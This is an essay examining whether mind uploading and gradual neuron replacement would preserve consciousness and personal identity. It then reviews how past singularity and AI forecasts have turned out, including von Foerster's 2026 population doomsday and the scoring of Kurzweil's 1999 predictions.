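Under the merger forecast, humans survive, and that claim could be false even if all the technology works. Suppose that by 2076 computers are running a billion uploads, each with the name and memories of someone who once had a body. If those people are still alive as uploads, humans have merged with their machines, but if each of them died when a technician sliced up the brain, machines that resemble humans have replaced them. Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, lists "fusion" and "replacement" as separate scenarios, but here the same events would occur in both. The uploads would say they felt fine either way, so waiting to see what happens wouldn't show whether this part of the forecast was right.

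Chalmers asks whether an upload will be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system, and whether it will be the same person. The person survives only if the answer to both is yes. To show how a conscious upload could be somebody else, Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. Philosophers call such twins qualitatively identical, because they have the same qualities, but not numerically identical, because there are two of them.

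### Replacing neurons one at a time

Nobody has a device that detects consciousness, or an accepted theory of why brains produce it. Biological theorists hold that only living systems can be conscious. Functionalists hold that what counts is how a system's parts affect one another, whatever their material. Chalmers sides with the functionalists, and his main argument imagines a slow operation:

1. Assume that an artificial part can do exactly what a neuron does, sending the same signals out whenever it receives the same signals in. (If neurons do something that no computer can compute, the argument never gets started.)
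2. A surgeon swaps one neuron for such a part. Its neighbours receive the same signals as before, so the rest of the brain carries on as it would have done, and so does the person's behaviour.
3. The surgeon continues until no neurons remain. Whenever anyone asks, the person claims to be conscious, just as they would have without the surgery.
4. If the finished system is not conscious, then consciousness vanished along the way, either suddenly or by fading.
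5. Suppose it vanished suddenly, with a single swap. The surgeon could have split that swap into ten smaller ones. Either consciousness fades over the ten, or one of them makes all the difference and the surgeon can split that one too. In the end, either there is fading or all of someone's experience hangs on a speck smaller than a neuron, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely.
6. Suppose it faded. At some stage the person might see only in black and white, while describing vivid colours and sincerely believing that nothing had changed. Somebody who functions normally would be badly wrong about their own experience.
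7. Both possibilities are hard to believe, so consciousness probably stays throughout, and the finished system has it.

In an earlier paper, *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers argues that the experiences would also be the same in kind. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) He imagines a silicon copy of part of someone's brain beside the original, with a switch to change between them. If the copy turned red experiences into blue ones, flicking the switch back and forth would make a tomato look alternately red and blue, yet the person would notice nothing, because the rest of the brain would receive the same signals either way.

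If these arguments work, consciousness depends on a system's pattern of causes and effects. Being a computer does too, so a simulated computer really computes. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, because being wet doesn't depend on such a pattern. But the arguments appeal to plausibility, and Chalmers admits it is logically possible that the operation would turn everybody into zombies, the philosophers' term for beings that behave like people but experience nothing.

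### Does it matter what the parts are?

The philosopher John Searle objected that the brain's pattern of causes could in principle be built from "a sequence of water-pipes", as *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* quotes him, and he thought the pipes would not be conscious. Ned Block made a similar point by imagining the population of China organised like a brain. Chalmers replies that nobody knows how living tissue could be conscious either, and he thinks this is as hard to explain as consciousness in silicon. His reply gives no positive reason to think the pipes would be conscious, so the case for that still rests mostly on the replacement argument.

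Searle had already considered such an operation in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). In one version, he goes blind as the chips go in. When the doctors hold up a red object, he wants to shout that he can't see, but he hears his own voice calmly reporting something red. Chalmers points out that the thought "I'm going blind" would be new, even though every part of the brain is still doing what it did before. The thought would then occur without any corresponding change in the brain, which is an awkward result for somebody who believes that brains produce minds.

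Jesse Prinz, another philosopher who thinks biology may matter, doubts the whole scenario. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2013), he argues that Chalmers's case for a singularity, if it worked, would imply that the singularity already exists. He criticised uploading at a seminar that Richard Brown described in *The Singularity, Again*. Prinz argued that the upload says it is conscious because the thought experiment stipulates that it behaves exactly like someone who is. He said that taking its word therefore begs the question against anyone who thinks biology matters, and concluded that nobody could ever know whether it is conscious. Chalmers answered that people should take such reports at face value unless they have a specific reason for doubt.

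Brown suggested that someone could upload, examine their experience, then return to their biological brain and see whether they remembered having been conscious. Prinz was not persuaded, and compared the case to Daniel Dennett's view of dreams, on which people wake up believing that they had experiences during the night when they had none. In *Artificial You* (2019), Susan Schneider proposes a less exotic test, in which surgeons would fit a chip in a brain region that supports consciousness and ask the patient what had changed. A report of loss would be real evidence against that chip, but a report of no change would be much weaker evidence in its favor, because a chip that perfectly replaced the region's function would produce that report whether or not it supported any experience.

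Prinz seems right that a perfect duplicate's testimony proves nothing by itself. But Chalmers's argument also relies on how strange it would be for a normally functioning person to be so wrong about their own mind. How strange that seems depends on what one already believes. In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel asks whom the argument is meant to convince. A committed biological theorist already accepts that an all-silicon duplicate would wrongly claim to be conscious, and need not find it much harder to accept that a half-silicon person would be half wrong.

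Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, looks for an alternative to fading. He assumes, among other things, that consciousness has vague boundaries, as baldness does. In that case, the operation might pass through a stage where there is no definite answer to whether the patient is conscious, without experience dimming first and without any single neuron making the difference.

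Saad argues in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* that most proposed links between consciousness and biology would not decide whether AI can be conscious. A biological theorist needs the stronger claim that consciousness requires biological states, at least as a matter of natural law. Evidence that human consciousness depends on particular chemicals does not establish this, because something else might serve the same function.

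Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch doubt uploading because their integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical wiring of the hardware, rather than to living tissue. On that theory, a brain simulated on an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness, while artificial neurons physically connected like real ones might have plenty. If the theory is right, gradually replacing neurons inside the skull could preserve consciousness that uploading would lose.

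The replacement argument is a good reason to doubt that a system is ruled out merely because it is made of silicon. But the argument covers only systems that duplicate the brain part by part, and engineers can duplicate only what they have measured. It doesn't apply to an AI that learned to imitate a dead person from messages and videos, however convincing its conversation.

### What makes someone the same person?

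The rest of this discussion assumes that uploads are conscious. Whether an upload is the same person who was scanned depends on what makes anyone the same person from one year to the next. On the *biological view*, a person survives only if their brain or living organism does. The *psychological view* requires the right kind of mental continuity, in which memories persist and earlier mental states cause later ones. On the *further-fact view*, someone could know every physical and mental fact about the case and still not know whether the person had survived. A soul would be one such fact, though Chalmers thinks the view is compatible in principle with materialism.

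| View | Destructive uploading | Nondestructive uploading | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Death | The original survives and the upload is someone new | Death, once too little living brain remains |
| Psychological | Survival | Both continue the same mind, so the view needs an extra rule | Survival |
| Further-fact | Unknown | Whether the upload is also a survivor is unknown | Probably survival, if consciousness never breaks off |

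The biological row leaves out a disagreement. A theorist who cares about the whole organism, rather than the brain, might allow that a living body with an artificial brain is still the same animal, as a body with an artificial heart is. That reasoning would not apply to someone whose mind had moved to a data centre. The extra rule that the psychological view needs could come from a closest-continuer theory, which says that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. That being is the original body while it lives, and the upload once the body is gone.

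Philosophers are divided. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards the psychological view, 17 per cent the biological view and 12 per cent the further-fact view. Asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter elsewhere, 38 per cent said the person would survive and 31 per cent said the person would die. Supporters of the psychological view favoured survival by 67 per cent to 22, while supporters of the biological view favoured death by 70 per cent to 12. In the survey's 2020 round, about 28 per cent said a person would survive having their brain replaced with a digital emulation, and 54 per cent said the person would die. Some of those who chose death presumably doubted that the emulation would be conscious.

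### The duplicate and the hundred months

The pessimist's best argument starts with a scan that does no damage. Technicians upload a man named Dave, and afterwards there are two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave goes home to Dave's house and friends, and it seems natural that he has the right to them because he is Dave, which means that DigiDave is not. But a destructive scan would have produced the same DigiDave. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn him into Dave. Most people would refuse to let a technician shoot them an hour after a successful scan, and destructive uploading differs mainly in that the original dies during the scan instead of an hour later.

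An optimist can answer with the closest-continuer theory, but then Dave's survival depends on what happens to a body in another room. Saying that BioDave and DigiDave are both Dave is worse, because it implies that BioDave is DigiDave, although by now they may be having quite different thoughts.

Gradual replacement points the other way. Surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same work. After a month he is surely still Dave, and no later month changes more than the first one did. Let Dave*ₙ* be the man after *n* months. Then

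Dave = Dave₁ = Dave₂ = … = Dave₁₀₀,

and Dave₁₀₀ has no biological brain. To reject the conclusion, somebody has to say that one of these operations killed him. The surgeons could split that operation into smaller ones, down to a single neuron, and neurons die in healthy people without anyone holding a funeral.

Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave survives it over a hundred months, he should survive it over a hundred hours, and it is hard to see why minutes or seconds would be different. The limit is replacing the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading. The two arguments have opposite conclusions about the same procedure, so at least one of them must be unsound.

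The pessimist might say that the argument from small steps resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. Perhaps Dave largely survives each month but is mostly gone by the hundredth. Chalmers replies that people's brains also replace their matter over the years, and few would say that this slowly kills them. He thinks the pessimist does better to argue that a person survives because of the intermediate stages. If shipwrights replace a ship's planks one by one, most people call the result the same ship, whereas a replica built from the same plans is a new one.

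The speeding-up looks like the weakest part of the optimist's case. If the surgeons take a minute, each new part can exchange signals with old parts before those disappear. A millionth of a second is too short for a neuron to send even one signal, so at that speed no new part ever works alongside an old one, and the surgeons are copying the person and then killing the original. Fast and instant replacement therefore differ physically, though it is fair to ask why a person's life should depend on that difference.

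Chalmers finds neither argument decisive. His instincts favour the optimist, but he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading. He is confident that gradual uploading is the safest form and reasonably confident that people would survive it. He also expects the belief that it kills people to seem faintly ridiculous once friends and relatives have gone through it and behave normally. This is a sensible prediction about opinion, but opinion would change in the same way even if the procedure did kill people.

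Gradual replacement is the safest form of merger, but it needs the most difficult technology, which counts against the merger forecast. It requires billions of devices working inside a living brain, while destructive uploading can start from a dead one. The first people to upload would probably be the dying, who have the least to lose if the pessimist is right that an upload is not the same person.

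### Does survival need identity?

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people in Dave's position were worrying about the wrong thing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he discussed a case in which surgeons transplant the two halves of a brain into different bodies, where both work well. If only one transplant had succeeded, the patient would seem to have survived. Two successes can hardly be worse for the patient than one, yet the patient can't be identical to two different people. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, which the patient has with both people, rather than identity.

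Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply to the duplicate case is that, although Dave and DigiDave are not identical, DigiDave gives Dave most of what he wanted from staying alive. This reply leaves some practical questions open, such as which of them would own Dave's house.

The view that a person is just a pattern is the usual reason for thinking that uploading would work, but it also weakens the reason for wanting to upload. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that the usual wish to become a posthuman makes sense only if identity is a further fact, beyond physical and psychological continuity, because only then does one's own survival matter in the way people suppose. The pattern view denies any such fact, so someone who holds it can't consistently want to upload for the usual reason.

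The dilemma is less damaging to gradual replacement. If there is a further fact about survival, Chalmers thinks an unbroken stream of consciousness is very likely enough for it, so a person could care about personal survival and still accept the slow operation. If there is no such fact, he thinks uploading is a lot like waking up in the morning, because neither involves the deep kind of survival that people imagine, and life goes on well enough without it. An enthusiast can also want something other than personal survival, such as for someone with their memories to finish their book.

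### Could physics prevent a copy?

The pessimist's argument starts from a duplicate of a person, which may be impossible to make. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explored this possibility in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). A theorem of quantum mechanics rules out perfectly copying an unknown quantum state. Software can still be copied because a computer's ones and zeros stay the same whatever the individual electrons do. Aaronson asks whether the brain has a similar level at which a scanner could record everything relevant and ignore the rest. Whether a neuron fires can depend on a few molecular channels in its membrane, and chaotic processes might amplify such small events until they alter a decision. If the relevant details are quantum, a scanner could not read them all without disturbing them.

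Engineers might then be able to move a mind but not copy it exactly. Quantum teleportation moves a state from one place to another and necessarily destroys the original. BioDave and DigiDave could not both exist as exact versions of Dave, so the pessimist could no longer use their case to suggest that destructive uploading is death. Exact backups of the kind Kurzweil describes would also be impossible, and ordinary scanning would produce only an approximation.

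Aaronson presents this as a speculation that neuroscience might one day refute, and he doesn't claim the brain is a quantum computer. The evidence for his speculation is thin. Random molecular events disturb every brain all the time, and nobody thinks a slight fever makes someone a different person. An upload whose behaviour stayed within the range of that noise would seem close enough to count as the same person. The physics would matter only if the unreadable details carried something essential about the person, and nobody has found a reason to think they do.

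### Schneider on enhancement

Schneider's best-known view is that uploading "would not be a route to digital immortality but suicide", as she told Nautilus in *Would You Have Any Cosmetic Neurology Done*. She said the upload would not be conscious or the same person. In 2012, she and Joseph Corabi had argued that a person can't jump from a skull to a distant computer without passing through the places in between, because objects don't behave that way. Chalmers answered that some objects do, since a university or a database can move to another town by decree. His answer works if people resemble universities in this respect, and the dispute is largely about whether they do.

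Her argument about enhancement applies more widely because it doesn't depend on uploading. Nautilus sets it out in terms of essential properties, which a thing must keep to go on existing. A person's matter can't be essential, because it is replaced over time and the person still exists. Kurzweil recognised this in 2005 and suggested that a person is a pattern that persists while the matter changes, like the shape of water flowing around a rock. But enhancement changes the pattern as well. If someone's mind grows "many millions-fold", as Kurzweil predicts, it is unclear how much of the original pattern remains, so his own theory gives little assurance that the person survives. Someone could end their life this way without knowing it, because the resulting being would remember choosing the procedure and feel glad about it.

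Chalmers thinks a person would reasonably count as surviving if engineers overhauled the mind one component at a time, with enough psychological continuity at every stage. Children become adults through roughly this kind of gradual change. Schneider's argument is still a sound warning, because nobody knows how much change is too much, and childhood is no guide to a change a million times larger. Her argument supports the claim that enhancement *may* kill the person, but calling it "suicide" requires more certainty about consciousness or identity than anyone has.

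### An implant in an intact brain

Most of these dangers disappear if the biological brain stays in place and keeps working. On the biological view the person survives because the brain does, and on the psychological view because their memories and character do. A further-fact theorist has no break in consciousness or duplicate to worry about. Even if Searle was right that silicon feels nothing, the person would still be conscious. The implant would do unconscious work and pass on the results, as much of the brain already does.

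Schneider's worry about too much change still applies, and a larger implant would make it more serious. At present the changes are small, but they can matter a great deal to the patient. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, received an experimental implant in 2010 that warned her of coming seizures. She came to feel that she and the device had become one. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, surgeons removed the device, and she grieved. Her sense of who she was had changed with the implant and changed again when she lost it. On any of the three views, though, she was numerically the same person throughout.

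Kurzweil's cloud link would start out as safe as this but become less safe over time. Suppose the artificial part holds 99.9 percent of someone's capacity when the biological brain dies of old age. A biological theorist would say that the person has died and left a large machine running. For a psychological theorist, the answer would depend on where the memories were stored. If the childhood memories existed only in the neurons, the survivor would have a vast mind but no memory of childhood. And if the artificial part could run by itself, a company could switch it on elsewhere while the person was still alive, which would repeat the problem of the two Daves.

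The implants that raise the fewest doubts about survival also do the least to help people keep pace with AI. Anyone who gave up their biological brain to think faster would be assuming that the resulting being would be conscious and would still be them, and philosophers have not agreed on either point.

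## How have earlier singularity forecasts turned out?

People have published dates for a singularity since the 1960s, and several of those dates have passed. The table lists the best-known forecasts, along with a 1960 forecast of a mathematical singularity in population growth and a cautious forecast by Chalmers.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
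| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | 1960 | Infinite world population, if past growth continues | 13 November 2026 | Did not happen |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 | Did not happen |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | A supercomputer powerful enough for human-level AI | Before 2010 | The computing power came early, the AI did not |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
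| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1996 | A singularity | 2021 | Did not happen; he had already withdrawn it |
| Hans Moravec | 1998 | Human-level AI | By 2040 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | A merger of humans and computers | 2045 | Open |
| David Chalmers | 2010 | No human-level AI within three decades | Until 2040 | Open |

Until a singularity happens, a list like this can contain only forecasts that have failed and forecasts that haven't come due. The failures are therefore weak evidence about whether a singularity will ever happen, but they are more useful for showing how people get the dates wrong.

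Good claimed only that his machine would more likely than not be built by the date he gave, and someone who gives many events a 51 per cent chance should be wrong about nearly half of them. An early argument for an intelligence explosion, quoted in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of past forecasts, helps to explain why such dates seemed reasonable. It held that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby by spending many times as much, and a baby Newton by spending a little more.

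Moravec, a robotics researcher, made a similar assumption about hardware. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that matching the brain would take about 10 trillion operations a second, and he extended the trend in computer speed to estimate when a supercomputer would reach that figure. Japan's Earth Simulator passed it in 2002, well ahead of his date, but nobody had software that could make it think. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, describe a class of such forecasts as "Moore's law hence AI". They point out that these forecasts work only if AI needs no new ideas, which forecasters often don't try to show. Moravec was partly right, since much of the later progress in AI came from training systems with more computing power, but the trend in hardware wasn't enough to predict when AI would match the brain.

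Yudkowsky was a teenager when he published his date, and he later marked the essay obsolete. Vinge's range has four years left.

### The curve that reached infinity

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", a paper in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, is the clearest test so far of what happens when someone fits a curve with a singularity to real data. It had nothing to do with AI.

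Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population down, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that humans are different because they can communicate. A larger population can form a stronger coalition against nature, so the growth rate should rise with the number of people, *N*. They wrote this as

d*N*/d*t* = *aN*^(1 + 1/*k*),

where *a* and *k* are constants. They found 24 published estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and chose the constants that fitted them best. The best value of *k* was 0.99, which makes the exponent almost exactly 2. (In the feedback equation for AI, this is the case *p* = 2.) The solution is

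*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *t* is the date in years. The population doubles each time about half of the remaining time has passed, and it becomes infinite when *t* reaches 2026.87, which falls in mid-November 2026. The margin of error on that date was five and a half years either way, so naming the day was partly a joke. It was also von Foerster's birthday.

The next table compares the formula with the best figures available now.

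| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 95 million | 170 to 300 million (estimates) |
| 1800 | 830 million | about 1 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 1993 | 5.6 billion | 5.6 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion |
| January 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

The formula fits world population well for the last few hundred years before 1960, but for the early centuries it gives about half of even the lowest modern estimates. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* therefore overstates the fit when it calls it extremely accurate from year 1 to 1958. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer gave a plausible reason for the good fit in the later period. When food limits population, more people means more inventors, whose better tools produce more food, which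 keeps more people alive. This is the same kind of feedback loop as Good's, with people in place of machines.

The loop broke because better living conditions stopped leading to larger families. According to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), the population had grown because medicine, hygiene and food production kept more children alive, rather than because people had more babies. Once fewer children died, parents chose to have fewer, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline.

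It is less clear when the loop broke. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) reports the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen's explanation that the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s. The formula required that rate to keep rising, so its central assumption failed within a few years of publication. But at the peak, the population was growing by more than 2 per cent a year, while the formula gave about 1.5 per cent for the same years. The real population therefore moved ahead of the curve, which took decades to catch up.

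For a long time, the forecast therefore impressed observers who compared only the population totals. Umpleby, who followed it for many years, lists a 1975 note in *Science* called "Is Doomsday on Target?" and one from 1987 called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it began to fall behind in about 1993. The two accounts differ by a year because the actual and forecast populations were nearly equal at the time. Anyone who extends a trend in AI today could make the same mistake, since a total can stay on the curve long after the process behind it has changed.

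The data also supported the date less strongly than the title suggested. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that moving doomsday to about 2100 and setting *k* to 1.17 also gives a reasonably good fit.

Von Foerster and his co-authors said only what would happen if the population kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They also said this could be avoided by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and IBTimes UK reports that it is now slightly less than half. They had discussed measures such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children, but in most countries parents chose to have fewer children.

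An essay read on SSC Podcast (2019), which describes itself as "very speculative", treats the failure as a hint about AI. It argues that the old loop needed wealth to produce more people, who produced more ideas, and stopped when wealth no longer led to more people. If money could instead buy AIs that do research, the loop might start again. The population record therefore doesn't clearly support either side, since a feedback loop did drive accelerating growth for centuries but then ended for a reason absent from the earlier data.

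### How accurate were Kurzweil's 1999 predictions?

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made detailed predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Two of those years have passed, so he has a longer record than most futurists.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, checked the predictions for 2009. They divided the predictions into 172 statements, and nine volunteers judged as many as they could, in random order, making 531 judgements in total. Because "2009" evidently meant "in about ten years", a statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011.

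Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. He again used a random order and a five-point scale, as described in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. The table shows the results, taken from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, beside the earlier ones. The columns don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

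| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

Kurzweil's share of true or weakly true statements fell from 42 per cent for predictions ten years ahead to 24 per cent for those twenty years ahead. The comparison is slightly unfair to him, because the first group of volunteers allowed his predictions two extra years to come true, while the second had to judge them as of 2019.

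Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned scored his 2009 predictions far higher, at 102 out of 108 (94 per cent) and 127 out of 147 (86 per cent). Another group of volunteers, on the site Youtopia, was harsher than Armstrong's and rated only 30 per cent of the 2009 statements true or weakly true, according to *Assessing Kurzweil*. Their scoring was neither blinded nor randomised, so it deserves less weight.

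Armstrong and colleagues thought 42 per cent was impressive, because many of the predictions were specific and a specific prediction can fail in many ways. How impressive is hard to judge, because nobody else made predictions on the same questions in 1999. Counting statements is also a crude way to score a forecaster. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored one out of two, even though the correct statement predicted little change. Many of the other statements would succeed or fail together, because they depend on the same trend in computing.

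Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Kurzweil's model, in which exponential trends in computing continue, deserves more attention than his personal judgement. He does not seem to learn much from his mistakes if he scores most of them as successes. He could score his 2045 forecast just as generously, because "merged" is vague.

Some readers of these results have suggested that Kurzweil's predictions are usually right but early. If they are always ten years early, the merger moves from 2045 to 2055. If things take twice as long as he expects, the forty years he allowed in his 2005 book become eighty, and the merger moves to 2085, beyond the fifty-year horizon. Neither rule fits all his predictions, since some were on time and others may never come true.

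### Predictions about bodies and brains

The published percentages combine all subjects, but a merger depends on medicine and neuroscience as well as computing. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* who had graded the predictions himself thought Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but generally made much better predictions about software. The examples mostly support this view.

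Kurzweil expected neural networks to be in wide use by 2019, and they were, although many experts in 1999 would have dismissed the idea. He also expected machine translation in ordinary conversation and glasses that caption speech for deaf people, and both became practical at about the time he predicted. His hardware predictions were worse. He thought computer circuits would commonly be made from lattices of carbon nanotubes by 2019, but chips are still made of silicon. The volunteers all judged that he was wrong to predict a convincing artificial sense of touch, available everywhere.

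His predictions about the body were further off. He expected life expectancy to exceed one hundred by 2019, but it is still about 85 in the longest-lived countries. He also expected paraplegics to walk and climb stairs routinely with nerve stimulation and robotic supports. A few people can do this in trials, but it is far from routine.

Kurzweil's 1999 prediction most relevant to a merger is for 2029. By then, he wrote, engineers would have perfected high-bandwidth connections to the brain, and implants to improve memory and reasoning would be coming onto the market. With three years left, the connections are still slow and no company sells such an implant.

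Other forecasts about brain technology have done no better. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED audience that researchers could build a human brain in a computer within ten years, but nobody has done so. In 2017 Musk told Wait But Why that people without disabilities might be able to use Neuralink's device in eight to ten years, depending on regulators. That period ends in 2027, and the company has only just received permission for a pivotal trial in patients.

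These cases are too few to establish an error rate, but they suggest that Kurzweil could be roughly right about AI and still be decades early about merging. The sixteen years he allows between human-level AI and the merger would then be too short, unless the AI speeds up the neuroscience.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

Kurzweil and the others in the first table are famous partly because their forecasts were bold. For a broader sample, Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 to 2012. They reduced each of the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI to a single year. Those years varied widely, and experts' dates were often fifty years apart.

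Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular suspicions about such dates. The first is that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, called this the Maes-Garreau law after two people who had suggested it to him, but admitted that he had not checked it against many predictions. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22 per cent) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

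AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version with 65 predictions, gives even stronger evidence against the law. If people placed AI at the end of their own lives, older forecasters would expect a shorter wait, but the correlation between age and expected wait was −0.017, which is close to zero. Kelly's wording can also be read as a weaker claim, that most forecasters expect to *live to see* the technology. That could easily be true even if fear of death didn't influence the forecasts, because a forty-year-old who expects AI in twenty years will probably be alive at sixty.

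The evidence gave more support to the other suspicion, that forecasters always put AI about twenty years away. Among predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 34 per cent put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The non-experts' predictions had almost the same pattern, as did the 15 predictions that had already failed. A twenty-year forecast suits the forecaster because it is near enough to make the work seem important but too distant to be checked soon.

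Their most quoted conclusion, that experts do no better than anyone else, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column identifying experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. As a result, Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed this was an error.

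Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. The share that put AI 10 to 25 years ahead was 54 per cent among AGI researchers, 47 per cent among futurists, 27 per cent among other AI researchers and 13 per cent among everyone else. The groups were small, but the people most committed to the subject tended to give the nearest dates. Similarly, AI Impacts found that surveys often gave dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people. People with exciting views are more likely to publish them, so a list of famous forecasts will probably lean early.

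A forecast that always puts AI twenty years away gives little information about when it will arrive. In recent surveys of AI researchers, however, the expected date has moved earlier. The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the latest one.

The old predictions may also turn out better than Armstrong and Sotala expected. When they wrote in 2012, most of the predicted dates were still in the future, so they could show that the forecasters disagreed but not that most of them were wrong. The median date in their data was 2030, which seemed fanciful to many people at the time but is close to several serious forecasts now.

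### Forecasts of twenty years and more

General research on forecasting offers limited help because few people have tested forecasts over such long periods. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked for past exercises that had forecast at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. The forecasts were often too vague to judge and rarely included probabilities. There was also usually no simple rule to compare them with, such as assuming that nothing would change, so nobody could tell how hard a correct forecast had been to make.

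The psychologist Philip Tetlock has the best data on forecasts over shorter periods. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 experts who made thousands of forecasts about politics and economics, mostly a few years ahead. On average they did little better than simple rules. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner wrote that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance by about five years out, and that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead beyond the obvious.

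Tetlock has since found a partial exception. In 2023 he and his colleagues published results for forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat people with only general knowledge at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to national borders. Tetlock's group chose these subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, because in most years neither changes, whereas a singularity would involve very rapid change.

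Technology may be more predictable than politics, at least when it depends on computing. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 a panel convened by Richard Albright judged that about 80 per cent of the predictions about computers and communication had come true, compared with fewer than half in every other field. This resembles the split in Kurzweil's record, but it comes from different forecasters and covers 33 years. It gives some reason to trust long-range predictions about computers, and much less reason to trust those about brain surgery.

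### When caution was the mistake

Sceptics have also been wrong, although their mistakes attract less attention. Until human-level AI arrives, each passing year seems to support those who say it is not coming soon over those who predict it. Sceptics also give dates less often, which makes their mistakes harder to identify.

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in a paper for the RAND Corporation. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with remarkable foresight, since he predicted that the field's optimism would fade and understood why computers would struggle with ambiguous language. But he also suggested that computers might be near the limit of their abilities, and that no one could yet work directly towards building intelligent ones. He was right about the next two decades, but computers were not near their limit, and they later beat every human at chess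 and could translate between languages.

A forecast about the board game Go failed more clearly. In 1997, after Deep Blue won at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat humans at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 19 years later, so Hut's estimate was off by at least as large a factor as Kurzweil's worst predictions.

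Recent forecasts of AI benchmark scores have often been too low, even over a few years. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best system then scored about 7 per cent. They expected about 13 per cent by the middle of 2022 and 52 per cent by 2025. The actual score in mid-2022 was 50 per cent, close to what they had expected for 2025.

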